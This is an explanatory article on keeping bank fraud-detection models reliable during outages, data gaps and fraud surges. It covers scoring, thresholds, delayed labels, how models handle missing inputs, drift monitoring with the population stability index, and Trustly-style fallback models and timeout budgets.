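# Keeping machine-learning fraud detection in banks reliable during outages, data gaps and fraud surges

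## How a bank checks a payment or loan for fraud

Fraud detection in banking means telling genuine customers' payments and loan applications from those of thieves and impostors. Banks long relied mainly on hand-written rules, such as refusing a card used in two distant countries within an hour. Many now also use a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past payments what fraud tends to look like. The model gives each new payment a fraud score, an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent.

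The system can wrongly approve a fraudulent transaction or refuse a genuine payment, which is called a false decline. Every bank makes some of both errors every day. How many it makes depends on whether data arrives from several sources, computers answer within a fraction of a second, and criminals behave roughly as they did when the model was trained. Any of these conditions can fail, sometimes more than one at once.

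### A card payment

Suppose someone buys a pair of shoes online for €60. The merchant (the shop) sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or payment firm that collects card money for the shop. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network routes it to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route. The money moves between the banks later.

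Before the issuing bank answers a payment request, it checks authorisation and fraud separately. For authorisation, it looks up whether the card is valid, whether anyone has reported it stolen, whether the account holds enough money and whether the payment would break a limit. People in the industry also use "authorisation" for the whole exchange of messages. For fraud, the bank has to guess whether the person using the card is the cardholder, because a thief with a working card number and access to an account with enough money can pass every authorisation test. Either check can fail while the other still works, so a bank may lose its fraud model but still know every customer's balance, or the reverse. If the bank does not answer at all, the card network may approve or decline the payment in its place, which is called stand-in processing.

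Companies other than the bank also score the payment for fraud. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes two such systems. Stripe Radar works at the payment gateway, the service that connects an online shop to the card system, and lets merchants add their own rules on top of its score. Visa Advanced Authorization scores payments inside the card network. Stripe reports that Radar cuts fraudulent charges by more than half, but this is the vendor's claim about its own product.

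### From features to a score

A model cannot read a payment as a person would. It needs a row of inputs, or features, such as the amount or the age of the device. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, profile a card-fraud system at a European retail bank. They call it representative, so its figures are better taken as an illustration than as one bank's audited record. The system handles about 4.2 million card payments a day, or 49 a second on average, and has 200 milliseconds for each. In that time it must assemble 87 features, run the model and generate an explanation of the result. The features fall into four groups:

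- the payment itself: amount, currency, type of merchant, sales channel
- place: how far the payment is from the cardholder's home region, and whether it crosses a border
- device and identity: whether the device matches a known one, and how the customer proved who they were
- recent behaviour: the number and total value of payments over the last hour, day and week, against that cardholder's own history

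Features that come from the same source form a feature group, and they tend to go missing together. The amount and currency arrive inside the payment request, so they are nearly always available. The hourly and daily counts exist only if the bank updates a running tally after every payment. Device and location data may come from a data provider, an outside company that the bank's computers have to query within the 200 milliseconds.

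The model in this profile consists of 250 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of at most six yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €400? has this device appeared before?) that ends in a small positive or negative number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each one correcting part of the error that the earlier ones left. To score a payment, the program adds up the 250 numbers to get a sum *s* and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

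score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of −7 gives a score of 0.09%, close to this bank's fraud rate of about 0.08% of payments. A sum of +1 gives 73%. So a payment looks suspicious only if many trees together add a good deal to its sum.

The score is a probability only if the bank has calibrated it, meaning that about 30% of payments with a score of 30% are fraud. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com point out that this is hard to maintain, because the fraud rate can change quickly and a calibration based on last quarter's data becomes outdated.

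### From a score to a decision

If the score is above a threshold, the system declines the payment, holds it or sends it for review. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) presents an online-banking system whose developers choose the threshold while testing the model. The live system then only has to compare each score with the threshold, which is fast. But the threshold suits the conditions of the test, so someone has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

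Banks use hand-written rules alongside the model. Tax and colleagues describe investigators finding a new kind of fraud and writing a rule to catch similar cases. A decision system combines the rules with the model's score, which may conflict with them, then lets the request through, blocks it, asks the customer for extra verification or opens an investigation. At the bank Mestre and colleagues profile, the payment's value and the model's margin of confidence determine whether a suspicious payment is blocked automatically or sent to a human analyst. An analyst can write a rule in an afternoon, without waiting for enough examples to retrain the model.

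### An instant transfer

A cardholder can dispute a card payment weeks later, but most instant transfers can't be disputed this way. Transfers on Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, settle in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. Pix carried 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of the system from public data.

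When a customer sends money to a friend, no merchant, acquirer or card network is involved. The paying bank checks the balance and the transfer limits. At night, transfers from an individual's account are limited to R$1,000 unless the customer has raised the cap. The bank then looks up the recipient in a national directory, which returns the type and age of the receiving account, its recent volume of payments, and any fraud markers or open reports from other institutions. The bank scores the transfer using this information and its own customer's history, then passes it, blocks it, or holds it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has reviewed the transfer by then, it goes through.

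That default means a bank's defence against fraud depends partly on when its analysts work. In one run of the simulator, 52% of the alerts from a fixed rule expired unread. When the researchers rescheduled the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived, that share fell to 2%.

Where to set the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that wrongly blocking a genuine customer does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount. Blocking then makes sense when the expected loss from letting the transfer through is larger than the expected harm from stopping it, that is, when the probability of fraud exceeds

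harm / (harm + amount)

For a transfer of R$1,975, the average size of a confirmed Pix fraud, the harm from blocking a genuine payment is R$89.50 and the break-even probability of fraud is 4.3%. For a transfer of R$100, the break-even probability is 34%. A single threshold for all transfers is therefore too strict for small ones or too lenient for large ones. These figures ignore the chance of getting the money back, which is small. In 2025 the official recovery mechanism returned 9% of the value in accepted claims, mostly because the receiving accounts no longer held enough. The figures also assume that annoying a customer costs the bank R$50, and a bank that used a higher figure would block less.

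A lender usually has minutes or days to decide on a loan application, longer than a bank has for a payment. The lender checks whether the applicant is a real person with the income and documents they present, while for a payment the bank checks whether a known customer is making it. Loans also involve larger sums, and the fraud may be discovered only when the repayments stop.

### Why the true answer arrives late

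A bank doesn't know at the moment of payment whether it judged the payment correctly. It learns the answer, called a label, when an investigator reviews the case or a customer reports a strange charge. For card fraud, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that labels arrive after several days, once customers have had time to react, and that payment firms commonly monitor a model's results for 120 days or more before judging it. Pix victims have 80 days to contest a transfer. Zeimarani and colleagues used the central bank's complaint statistics to model how quickly victims report fraud, with about a third taking a median of 20 minutes and the rest a median of five days.

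When a bank's system blocks a payment, the bank usually does not find out whether it was fraud, because there is no completed payment for anyone to report. Tax and colleagues describe this as a bias in the data that later models learn from. One remedy they suggest is a control group, a sample of requests that the automatic blocks leave alone. Complaints are a rough guide to fraud even when payments go through. Pix customers contest 0.030% of transfers, and the banks accept 0.0056% of transfers as fraud. At 2025 volumes, that is about 1.8 million complaints and 330,000 accepted cases a month. The real number of frauds is unknown because some victims never report them.

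The delay in confirming fraud matters most when something breaks. During an outage, a bank can count the payments it approves and declines, but it cannot know how many of the approved ones were fraudulent until much later. It therefore has to choose its emergency settings without knowing how much fraud they will let through. The delay also hides drift, a change over time in the data, or in what fraud looks like, that makes a trained model less accurate.

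### Recall, precision and PR-AUC

Once payments have been labelled as fraudulent or genuine, a bank can measure how well the model did. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments (0.1%) are fraudulent, the model might catch 80% of the frauds and wrongly flag 0.2% of the 999,000 genuine payments.

Recall is the share of fraud that the system catches. Here it catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and misses 200, so recall is 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are really fraud. The 0.2% of genuine payments flagged by mistake adds 1,998 alerts, for a total of 2,798. Only 800 of these are fraud, so precision is 29%, and the other 71% of alerts concern innocent customers.

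Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. The model above makes 2,198 mistakes in a million cases, which is 99.78% accuracy. A system that approved everything would make 1,000 mistakes and score 99.9% while catching no fraud.

Moving the threshold trades recall against precision. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Genuine payments flagged | Recall | Precision |
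|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 200 | 50% | 71% |
| Middle | 800 | 1,998 | 80% | 29% |
| Low | 900 | 9,990 | 90% | 8% |

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible threshold. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks payments at random scores about the fraud rate, here 0.001. PR-AUC is useful for comparing two models on the same data, but it does not describe performance at the threshold the bank uses. Because precision depends on the fraud rate, PR-AUC values from months with low and high fraud rates are not comparable. The measure also ignores payment amounts, so a missed €20 fraud weighs as much as a missed €20,000 one.

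Mestre and colleagues' illustrative bank does rather better than the example, with a recall of 83% and a precision of 71%. On 4.2 million payments a day, that would mean about 570 missed frauds and 1,140 false alarms. Those rates come from a held-out test set. If fraud made up a larger share of that set than of live payments, precision on live payments would be lower.

### Extreme stress, and the outages of November 2026

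An extreme stress scenario is a rare combination of problems, such as lost data, high volume and a fraud attack at the same time. A single slow data provider or a holiday rush that the bank has planned for does not qualify. The combination makes the scenario extreme because the remedy for one problem often depends on resources that another has used up. For example, analysts can cover for a missing feature group, but not if a surge in payments has already filled their queue.

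Outages, data gaps and fraud surges are not independent, so it is worth planning for them to happen together. When payments fail, customers and apps try again, which raises the volume, and criminals who hear about the outage can take advantage of it. If the three were independent and each struck on one day in a hundred, they would all coincide only once in a million days, or about 2,700 years.

On 16 November 2026, a single software bug slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, for much of the day. *'It is not cyber-related'* (Amure, 2026) reports that complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector began climbing at around 10 a.m. Eastern time, and that the bank said processing was back to normal by the evening. *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026) reports that some customers wrote on social media that they could not use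 their cards at cash machines or complete transactions in branches, while Chase maintained that customers still had access to their money.

Customers of other banks also reported problems. Bank of America drew about 2,000 complaints by 2 p.m., although it said its systems ran normally all day. This is partly because a transfer needs a working bank at both ends. U.S. Bank warned of delays on Zelle, the transfer service that the big American banks own jointly, even though U.S. Bank's systems had no direct problem and Zelle's operator said the network was fully operational (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

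A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent run of banking glitches to banks patching security holes in real time in response to AI. He also assured customers their money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). AI models now find software flaws much faster than before, and banks are hurrying to fix them before attackers exploit them. Bank of America had taken on 1,000 contractors for the work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The office of Senator Mark Warner also linked the banking outages to badly applied patches. Chase's statement on the day mentioned a bug but not a patch. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a faulty patch can introduce a bug.

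News coverage did not describe the Chase bug or the glitches Moynihan was explaining as failures of fraud detection. It also reported no wave of fraud alongside them, so they fall short of extreme stress as defined here. But if Moynihan is right that hurried patching is the cause, banks that run similar software will be making similar risky changes in the same weeks. An outage at one bank would then mean that an outage at another is more likely than the long-run average suggests.

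## What missing or wrong data does to a fraud score

A fraud model that loses part of its data usually keeps returning scores, and a score looks the same whether the inputs were complete, blank or twelve hours old. The problem may therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a slowdown in a bank's systems, like Chase's in November 2026, which customers notice within minutes.

### How data goes missing or wrong

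Data is missing when the bank requests it and does not receive it, usually because a provider is down or responds too late. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Trustly, which handles payments made directly from bank accounts. Trustly scores payments using Open Banking data, the account information a customer's bank shares with other firms. It connects to more than 99% of financial institutions in the United States, and each is a separate provider that can fail independently. When one fails, whole groups of features can be missing only for that bank's customers. The average share of missing data across all payments can then look normal even when every payment from that bank lacks account data.

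Stale data was correct when it was recorded but is now out of date. It can come from a delayed feed or from a stored copy that the bank has kept too long. In the Pix simulator that Zeimarani and colleagues built, the model uses directory data that is 12 hours old. If a victim reports a receiving account at 9 in the morning, the report doesn't reach the model until 9 in the evening. The delay hardly affects other features. For example, the number of payments an account has received over 12 months changes little in half a day, and in the simulator that count alone ranks a fraudulent transfer above a genuine one 98.6% of the time.

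Corrupted data arrives on time but with the wrong value or meaning. Tax and colleagues give the example of a team that runs a registration page and changes the age field from mandatory to optional. The fraud model that uses the field gets worse, although nobody has changed the model. In payments, an equivalent would be a shop's system that starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros. A €60 purchase then reaches the model as 6,000 and may well be declined. With the opposite mistake, a €1,975 fraud arrives as 19.75 and could look like a small purchase. A changed format can also turn valid values into missing ones. According to the documentation for *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, a model in the widely used free software library scikit-learn, negative category codes count as missing. If a provider renumbered its device types from −5 upwards, the model would therefore treat some of them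 as missing.

Data can be missing without any error. A new customer, for example, has no payment history. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that identity information is available for only about a quarter of transactions in the IEEE-CIS dataset, a public collection of online payments that researchers often use to test fraud models. Training data like this contains many blanks, nearly all with ordinary causes, and the blanks an outage produces look identical to them.

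### What a model does with a blank

Many models need a value for every input, so the software has to fill in any that are missing. The simplest choice is the average. *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, by the software company H2O.ai, explains that the company's linear models do this. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The software first rescales every feature so that its average is zero, so a blank filled with the average adds nothing to the sum. The payment is scored as if it were typical in that respect, and the typical payment is genuine.

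The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud. The sum *s* that a model converts into a score is in this form, so pieces of evidence add. Suppose a model starts every payment at −6.9, which corresponds to a fraud rate of 0.1%, and adds 3 for a new device, 2 for a foreign internet connection and 1.5 for an unusual amount. A thief's payment has all three, and the bank stops any payment that scores above 2%.

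| Data that reaches the model | Sum | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −6.9 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = −0.4 | 40% | stopped |
| No connection data | −6.9 + 3 + 1.5 = −2.4 | 8.3% | stopped |
| No device data | −6.9 + 2 + 1.5 = −3.4 | 3.2% | stopped |
| Neither | −6.9 + 1.5 = −5.4 | 0.45% | approved |

The 2% threshold corresponds to a sum of about −3.9, so this payment's sum can fall by 3.5 points before the payment gets through. Losing either the device data or the connection data alone would not be enough. But both may well come from the same provider and disappear together. The model's calculated odds of fraud would then fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the payment would get through.

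Lowering the threshold doesn't restore the lost evidence. To stop this payment, the bank would have to set the threshold below 0.45%, which would also stop every genuine payment of an unusual amount, because those payments now have the same score.

A more careful method scores the payment under every possible combination of the missing values and averages the results, weighted by how likely each combination is. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues call this the expected prediction in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (2020). Suppose that 5% of payments come from a new device and 2% from a foreign connection, independently of each other. The average over the four combinations is then 0.93%, twice the score from the simple method but still well under 2%. Real fraud signals tend to occur together, which would raise the average. Even so, an average over typical payments cannot show that this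 one came from a thief's phone.

### The branch that trees learn

Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used at the illustrative bank that Mestre and colleagues profile, need no filling in. Each yes-or-no question in a tree has a default branch, and a payment with a blank takes that branch. *XGBoost* (2016), which introduced one of the best-known programs for building such trees, describes how training chooses it. The program tries sending all the blanks one way, then the other, and keeps the direction that scores higher on

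G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ)

where L and R are the two sides of the split. In a fraud model, G is the number of frauds the model so far predicts on that side minus the number that occurred, and H is roughly the number predicted. The constant λ stops small groups from counting too much. Take an invented training set of 100,000 payments, in which the model initially gives every payment the overall fraud rate:

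| Device | Payments | Frauds predicted | Frauds that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 93,000 | 91.1 | 47 |
| New | 5,000 | 4.9 | 50 |
| Blank | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1 |

With λ set to 1, grouping the blanks with known devices scores about 366, and grouping them with new devices scores about 269, so the program sends blanks down the known-device branch. This is the right choice for the training data, because about one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent among both the blanks and the known devices. When the device provider fails, though, every payment goes down that branch, and the model treats even payments from devices the bank has never seen as if they came from known devices.

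If 40 of the 2,000 blank payments had been fraudulent, perhaps because thieves were hiding their devices, the same formula would have sent blanks to the new-device branch. During an outage, the model would then score every genuine customer as if they had just changed phones, and false declines would rise sharply. The same failure can therefore let fraud through at one bank and block honest customers at another, depending on why blanks occurred in the training data.

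If the training data had no blanks, the branch a blank follows at each split depends on the software. Scikit-learn sends it to whichever branch held more training samples, and H2O.ai's *Missing Values* describes the same rule. Since most payments are genuine, the larger branch will often be the one that lowers the fraud score. Khosravi and colleagues found that XGBoost always sent such blanks to the first branch, whatever the split tested. In their small test, which predicted medical insurance costs, this did worse than averaging the model's predictions over the likely values of the missing data when values went missing only after training.

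Filling gaps with zeros causes its own problems, because a zero can also be a real value. Making zero payments in the last hour is common and innocent, which is different from not knowing how many payments were made. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that its linear version treats blanks as zeros. Its tree version treats zeros as blanks if the data is in a compressed format that leaves them out, and as real values otherwise. A bank that trains on one format and scores live payments in the other can therefore give identical payments different scores. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for spotting fraud in business deposits made after hours, fills in zeros when a client's history is missing so that it can keep scoring. How safe that is depends on the feature, since a zero for past returned cheques would make a client look safer, but a zero for days as a client would not.

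A missing value can also be evidence. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives a medical example. Whether a patient takes blood thinners helps predict a severe brain injury, but a patient with such an injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is a sign of the injury. The paper distinguishes the probability of an outcome given the known values from its probability given both those values and the pattern of missing ones. The branch a decision tree learns for missing values is meant to estimate the second probability, which is more informative as long as values keep going missing for the same reasons. An outage abruptly changes those reasons. Modellers seldom record why data is missing. *To impute or not to impute* (2025) cites a review in which only seven of 96 papers that reported missing data suggested a reason for it.

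### Experiments with inputs removed

Polleti and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how much a model's performance will drop when it loses a feature group it relies on. They propose switching to a model trained without that group. Experiments that deliberately remove inputs give some idea of how much performance might drop.

The most direct evidence from payments comes from *InterFuse* (2026). The system combines a model of the current transaction with the outputs of four others, which cover the user's history, the card's history, the device's history and a graph of connections. The researchers removed the four one at a time, without retraining, and always kept the current-transaction model. Losing the user's history or the graph did the most damage, but even then the system stayed 2.86 to 3.80 points ahead of a baseline that had lost nothing. One reason may be that it tracks which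 outputs are available, so a missing output need not be treated as an ordinary value. However, when the researchers tested several missing outputs together, they removed each one independently, whereas a real outage tends to affect everything that depends on the same source.

*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from computer security of a model failing when most of its inputs are missing. The model had 78 inputs and scored 0.9992 out of 1 on a benchmark measure that combines precision and recall. Alerts from a real monitoring tool could reliably fill only four of those inputs, and the software set the rest to zero. The model then classified a real password-guessing attack as normal traffic. A smaller model with five inputs scored lower on the benchmark, at 0.9655, but identified the attack.

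*A Novel Graph Fraud Detector via Grouped Attribute Completion* (2026) estimates a missing feature from connected records in a network. On two fraud datasets, this beat filling in zeros at every level of missing data from 20% to 70%. The method works best when the connected records still have their data, which may not be the case if one provider serves them all. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) instead trains decision trees to rely less on inputs that are often missing. This only helps with gaps that occur in the training data, so the trees would not learn to avoid inputs from a device provider that never failed during that period.

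The pattern of missing values in a test matters as well as their number. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) compared scattered missing values with continuous blocks, which are closer to what an outage produces, across 64 datasets, none chosen to represent bank fraud. Even the best available model was 11.1 percentage points less accurate on blocks than on scattered missing values. Choosing a model by testing it on the wrong pattern lowered accuracy by a further 1.14 points on average, and by 2.46 points when 30% of values were missing. A bank that tests its model by deleting random values is therefore likely to overestimate its accuracy during an outage.

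### How a bank notices

The quickest way to detect missing data is to track the share of payments for which a feature is blank, counting each feature and each provider separately. The illustrative bank that handles 49 payments a second gets 490 in ten seconds. If 2% of them normally lack device data, that is about 10 blanks, and at 30% it is about 147. The bank has to count the blanks before any software fills them in. Stale data leaves no blanks, so the bank also has to store the time at which each value was last updated and raise an alarm when values get too old.

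Tax and colleagues describe simple automatic checks for corrupted data, which test whether a value lies in a sensible range (no negative ages), whether it is the same for everyone, and whether recent values resemble older ones. A bank can also run checks before new data goes live. *PersonaAgent* (2026) scores card transactions using stored summaries of spending behaviour, and its designers validate each refreshed batch offline so that a bad one does not reach live scoring unnoticed. If the system cannot retrieve the summaries, it returns the base score without them.

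The distribution of scores is a slower signal. With the recall and precision given for the illustrative bank, its model would raise about 3,900 alerts a day, or 164 an hour. Chance alone moves the hourly count by only about 13 either way, so an hour of data would clearly show a failure that halved the number of alerts. Five minutes would not be enough, because the bank would expect about 14 alerts and get 7, which happens by chance now and then. Alerts also vary with the time of day, so detecting the drop would take longer in practice.

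A bank can also send test transactions through the live system, using made-up payments whose correct scores it already knows. If the thief's payment in the example normally scores 40% and today scores 0.45%, the bank knows something is broken before a customer complains. The test payment must use the same lookups as real ones. If its device data comes from a saved file, it will score 40% even during a provider outage. Tax and colleagues recommend similar checks on a model once it is live, and note that people still have to write the test cases by hand for data other than text.

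All of these methods miss payments that never reached the model. To find them, the bank has to compare the payments it approved with the payments it scored. If it approved 176,000 payments in an hour and holds scores for 170,000, then 6,000 went through without a score. It should compare individual payments and not just totals, because 6,000 payments scored twice after a retry would make the totals match even if 6,000 others had no score.

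Once an alarm goes off, someone must decide whether a feed has broken and needs repair, or customers have changed their behaviour and the model needs to adapt. Tax and colleagues list telling the two apart automatically as an unsolved problem. A sudden change across all customers suggests a software cause, because fraudsters usually shift their methods gradually. But software changes can also look gradual, because companies often release new software to a small share of users first.

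### The population stability index

Banks need a single number for how far a feature or score has moved from its usual pattern, and the most common choice is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts payments into bins and compares each bin's expected share *e*, from a reference period, with its actual share *a*:

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the two patterns match, the index is zero. Any difference makes it positive, because (a − e) and ln(a / e) always have the same sign. Blanks can have a bin of their own. Suppose the blank rate for device data rises from 2% to 30%:

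- blank: (0.30 − 0.02) × ln(0.30 / 0.02) = 0.76
- filled: (0.70 − 0.98) × ln(0.70 / 0.98) = 0.09

The index is about 0.85. Azarm, Acar and van Zeelt (2024), in *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection*, computed it for seven features of about 49 million online transactions at the Dutch bank ING, comparing a model's training data with its test data. The highest value was 0.01, below their limit of 0.05. Many firms use 0.2 as a rule of thumb, according to Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

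A limit of 0.2 is loose for this purpose, because the blank rate in the example could climb from 2% to 12% without reaching it. The index can also stay below the limit during a short outage if it covers a long period. If a provider fails completely for one hour and the bank computes the index once a day, the daily blank rate rises to about 6% and the index to only 0.05, assuming steady traffic.

The order of the processing steps matters just as much. Suppose the feature is a count of payments in the last hour, which is zero for 90% of payments, and the software fills blanks with zeros before the index is calculated. The same jump in blanks, from 2% to 30%, now raises the share of zeros to about 93%, and the index is 0.01, no higher than the ING figure for a healthy feature.

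A fixed limit is hard to set because the index depends on sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of payments in the new sample, which is 0.18 for 50 payments and 0.00005 for an hour's traffic at the illustrative bank. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) works out the theory behind such figures, including how many payments a bank needs to detect a shift of a given size. It also shows how to trace a shift to the bins responsible and how to correct for testing many features at once. Without that correction, a bank that tests 87 features at the usual 5% level should expect about four false alarms each time. A statistically significant shift may still be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for change was highly significant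 but none of the changes mattered in practice.

The index also misses some faults completely. If a software error attaches each customer's device data to someone else's payment, every feature keeps exactly the same distribution and every index stays at zero, although the model is now scoring payments using the wrong device data. The index can miss stale data too, because twelve-hour-old data has nearly the same distribution as fresh data. It also contains no information about which payments were fraudulent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that comparing input distributions can expose bugs in the data pipeline but does not track whether the model has got worse.

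The 2026 paper *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a combination of checks on inputs, scores and the model's uncertainty, using the 590,540 payments in the IEEE-CIS dataset. The checks caught artificial changes to the inputs, including random noise added to features such as the amount, in every 30-day monitoring window. They missed cases where the inputs stayed the same and only their relation to fraud changed. The perfect detection rate for the artificial changes is little evidence of how well the checks would detect an hour-long outage at a data provider, because the test used added noise and much longer windows.

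Solozobov repeated the exercise on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The index for the inputs rose by up to 1.84 when the inputs shifted. It did not change when only the outcomes changed, because it never uses outcomes. Over 11 years the loans drifted so far from the original reference data that the combined alarm was already at its maximum in the later periods, before any artificial fault was added. A bank that never updates its reference data may therefore have an alarm that is always on.

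Monitoring overall decline rates and losses doesn't solve this problem either. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model that starts to rely on a proxy for a protected characteristic after retraining. The model declines 12.5% of transactions before and after the change, and the average fraud loss per transaction rises only from 0.023 to 0.024, but the model now declines different people. The paper's proposed monitor needs confirmed outcomes, so it would run weeks behind on live card payments.

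## Fallback models, time limits and retries

A bank that has spotted a missing feed still has to score incoming payments. It can send them to the main model with the missing data left blank, or switch to a fallback model that doesn't use that data. Polleti and colleagues, who work at Trustly, described in January 2025 how the company switches to a fallback model.

### Trustly's design

Normally, one main model scores every payment. The engineers planned three fallback steps to handle four kinds of failure: a provider sends no data, the data arrives corrupted, the main model is unavailable, or the main model answers too slowly.

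| Step | What happens | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the lost data | A similar model, trained without the affected feature group, scores the payment | Absent or corrupted data |
| Retry | The software calls the main model again, or another model that is available | Short interruptions and slow answers |
| Built-in model | A small model inside the application server, the program that handles the payment, produces the score | All the separate model services are down |

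*Securing Pay by Bank* (Polleti, 2025) describes a small model that is built into the main application and works whenever the application does. The application calls each of the other models as a separate service, so the built-in model can keep working when they fail. It uses fewer features, so it needs less memory.

*Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) gives a reason to train a new model without the missing input rather than run the old one with a gap. Suppose the age of a customer's device and the age of their phone number nearly always agree. A model trained on both may use only the device's age, because the phone number's age adds almost nothing. If the device data then disappears, the model has no substitute, even though the phone number's age would have worked nearly as well. A model trained without device data learns to use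 the phone number's age.

The system also has to detect when to switch to the fallback model. Polleti and colleagues call the routing trivial once staff have opened an incident and flagged the feature group as unhealthy. Until then, payments go to the main model. At the illustrative bank with 49 payments a second, a ten-minute delay would affect 29,400 payments, about 24 of them fraudulent. The software could instead switch whenever a payment has a blank, but that would also divert new customers whose blanks are ordinary. Corrupted data is harder to detect because it leaves no blank, so the fallback model helps only if another check has raised an alarm.

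### How many fallback models a bank needs

In an outage, each of N feature groups either arrives or doesn't, which makes 2^N combinations. The main model covers the case where all groups arrive, and no model can do anything when none do, so covering every partial outage takes 2^N − 2 fallback models. For groups A, B and C, the six models use AB, AC, BC, A, B and C. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), which is about medical prediction, gives the count as 2^P for P inputs because it includes the cases where all or none of the inputs are available.

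Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as N! (N factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N), which is the number of ways to order N things. For three groups this happens to equal the correct maximum, 6, so their example is right.

| Feature groups | 2^N − 2 | N! |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 |

The mistake makes full coverage look less practical than it is. A bank with five groups could plausibly train 30 models with an automated script. Groups from the same provider also fail together, so there are often fewer outages to plan for than the number of groups suggests. If ten groups come from four providers, the bank has 14 partial outages to plan for.

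If a bank's input data comes in N groups, it needs at least N models to cover every partial outage, one for each group on its own. If only device data survives, for example, only a model that needs nothing else can run. Those N models are also enough, since at least one group survives any partial outage. But a bank that kept only these would do badly in small outages. If it had four groups and lost only device data, it would have to score payments from a single group, such as recent behaviour, and ignore the other two.

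Trustly instead built one model for the absence of each group. These models handle a single failure well, but none covers two groups failing at once. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested a similar arrangement on 15 datasets. They trained one model without each feature, averaged the models that applied, and estimated any values still missing. With three features missing, accuracy was 3.27% better on average than with a single model that used estimated values. Training an exact model for every combination improved it by 5.27% but took much longer. For a dataset with eight features, training all 256 models took more than half an hour, compared with about a minute for eight models.

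### Which ones to keep

Polleti and colleagues suggest training the candidates, comparing them on past data and dropping any that add too little. If a model that uses only C performs as well as one that uses B and C, the bank should keep the C model, because it works whether or not B is available. The bank has to decide how small a difference in performance it can ignore.

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost also account for the likelihood of each outage. A fallback model's value is the chance that its outage occurs multiplied by its improvement over whatever the bank would otherwise use. The following invented example uses the illustrative bank, which receives about 140 fraudulent payments an hour. The recall figures assume the same number of false alarms throughout.

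| Missing data | Hours a year | Recall, main model with blanks | Recall, model trained without it | Extra frauds caught a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 20 | 45% | 75% | 840 |
| Device and place | 10 | 30% | 65% | 490 |
| Recent behaviour | 5 | 40% | 60% | 140 |
| Place | 10 | 78% | 80% | 28 |

If the bank can maintain only one fallback model, the one without device and place data may be the better choice, although the table seems to favour the one without device data. The model without device and place data also works when only the device data is missing, and still catches 65% of fraud. That is 20 points better than the main model, or 560 more frauds over 20 hours, which brings its total to 1,050. The model without device data would match that total only if its recall were 45% in the double outage, when the place data is missing too. If its recall there fell to 35%, its total would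 be 910.

Once the bank has the first model, adding the device-only model would catch only 280 more frauds a year, not 840. The model for missing location data is probably not worth keeping, since each model needs its own retraining, monitoring and tests.

A single fallback model without account data can serve the customers of any bank that is down, because Trustly converts the data from thousands of financial institutions into one standard format. An account feature should therefore mean the same thing whichever bank supplied it.

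### A budget of 300 milliseconds

The software that calls a model sets a timeout, after which it gives up on the call. Polleti and colleagues give the example of a client that needs an answer within 300 milliseconds and a timeout of 100 milliseconds. Three timeouts use up the 300 milliseconds, so the software can retry at most twice, and if both retries time out, it has no time left to call a fallback model.

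| Plan | 0–100 ms | 100–200 ms | 200–300 ms | If the main model never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry twice | main | main | main | no score |
| Retry once | main | main | fallback | fallback score, if it arrives in time |
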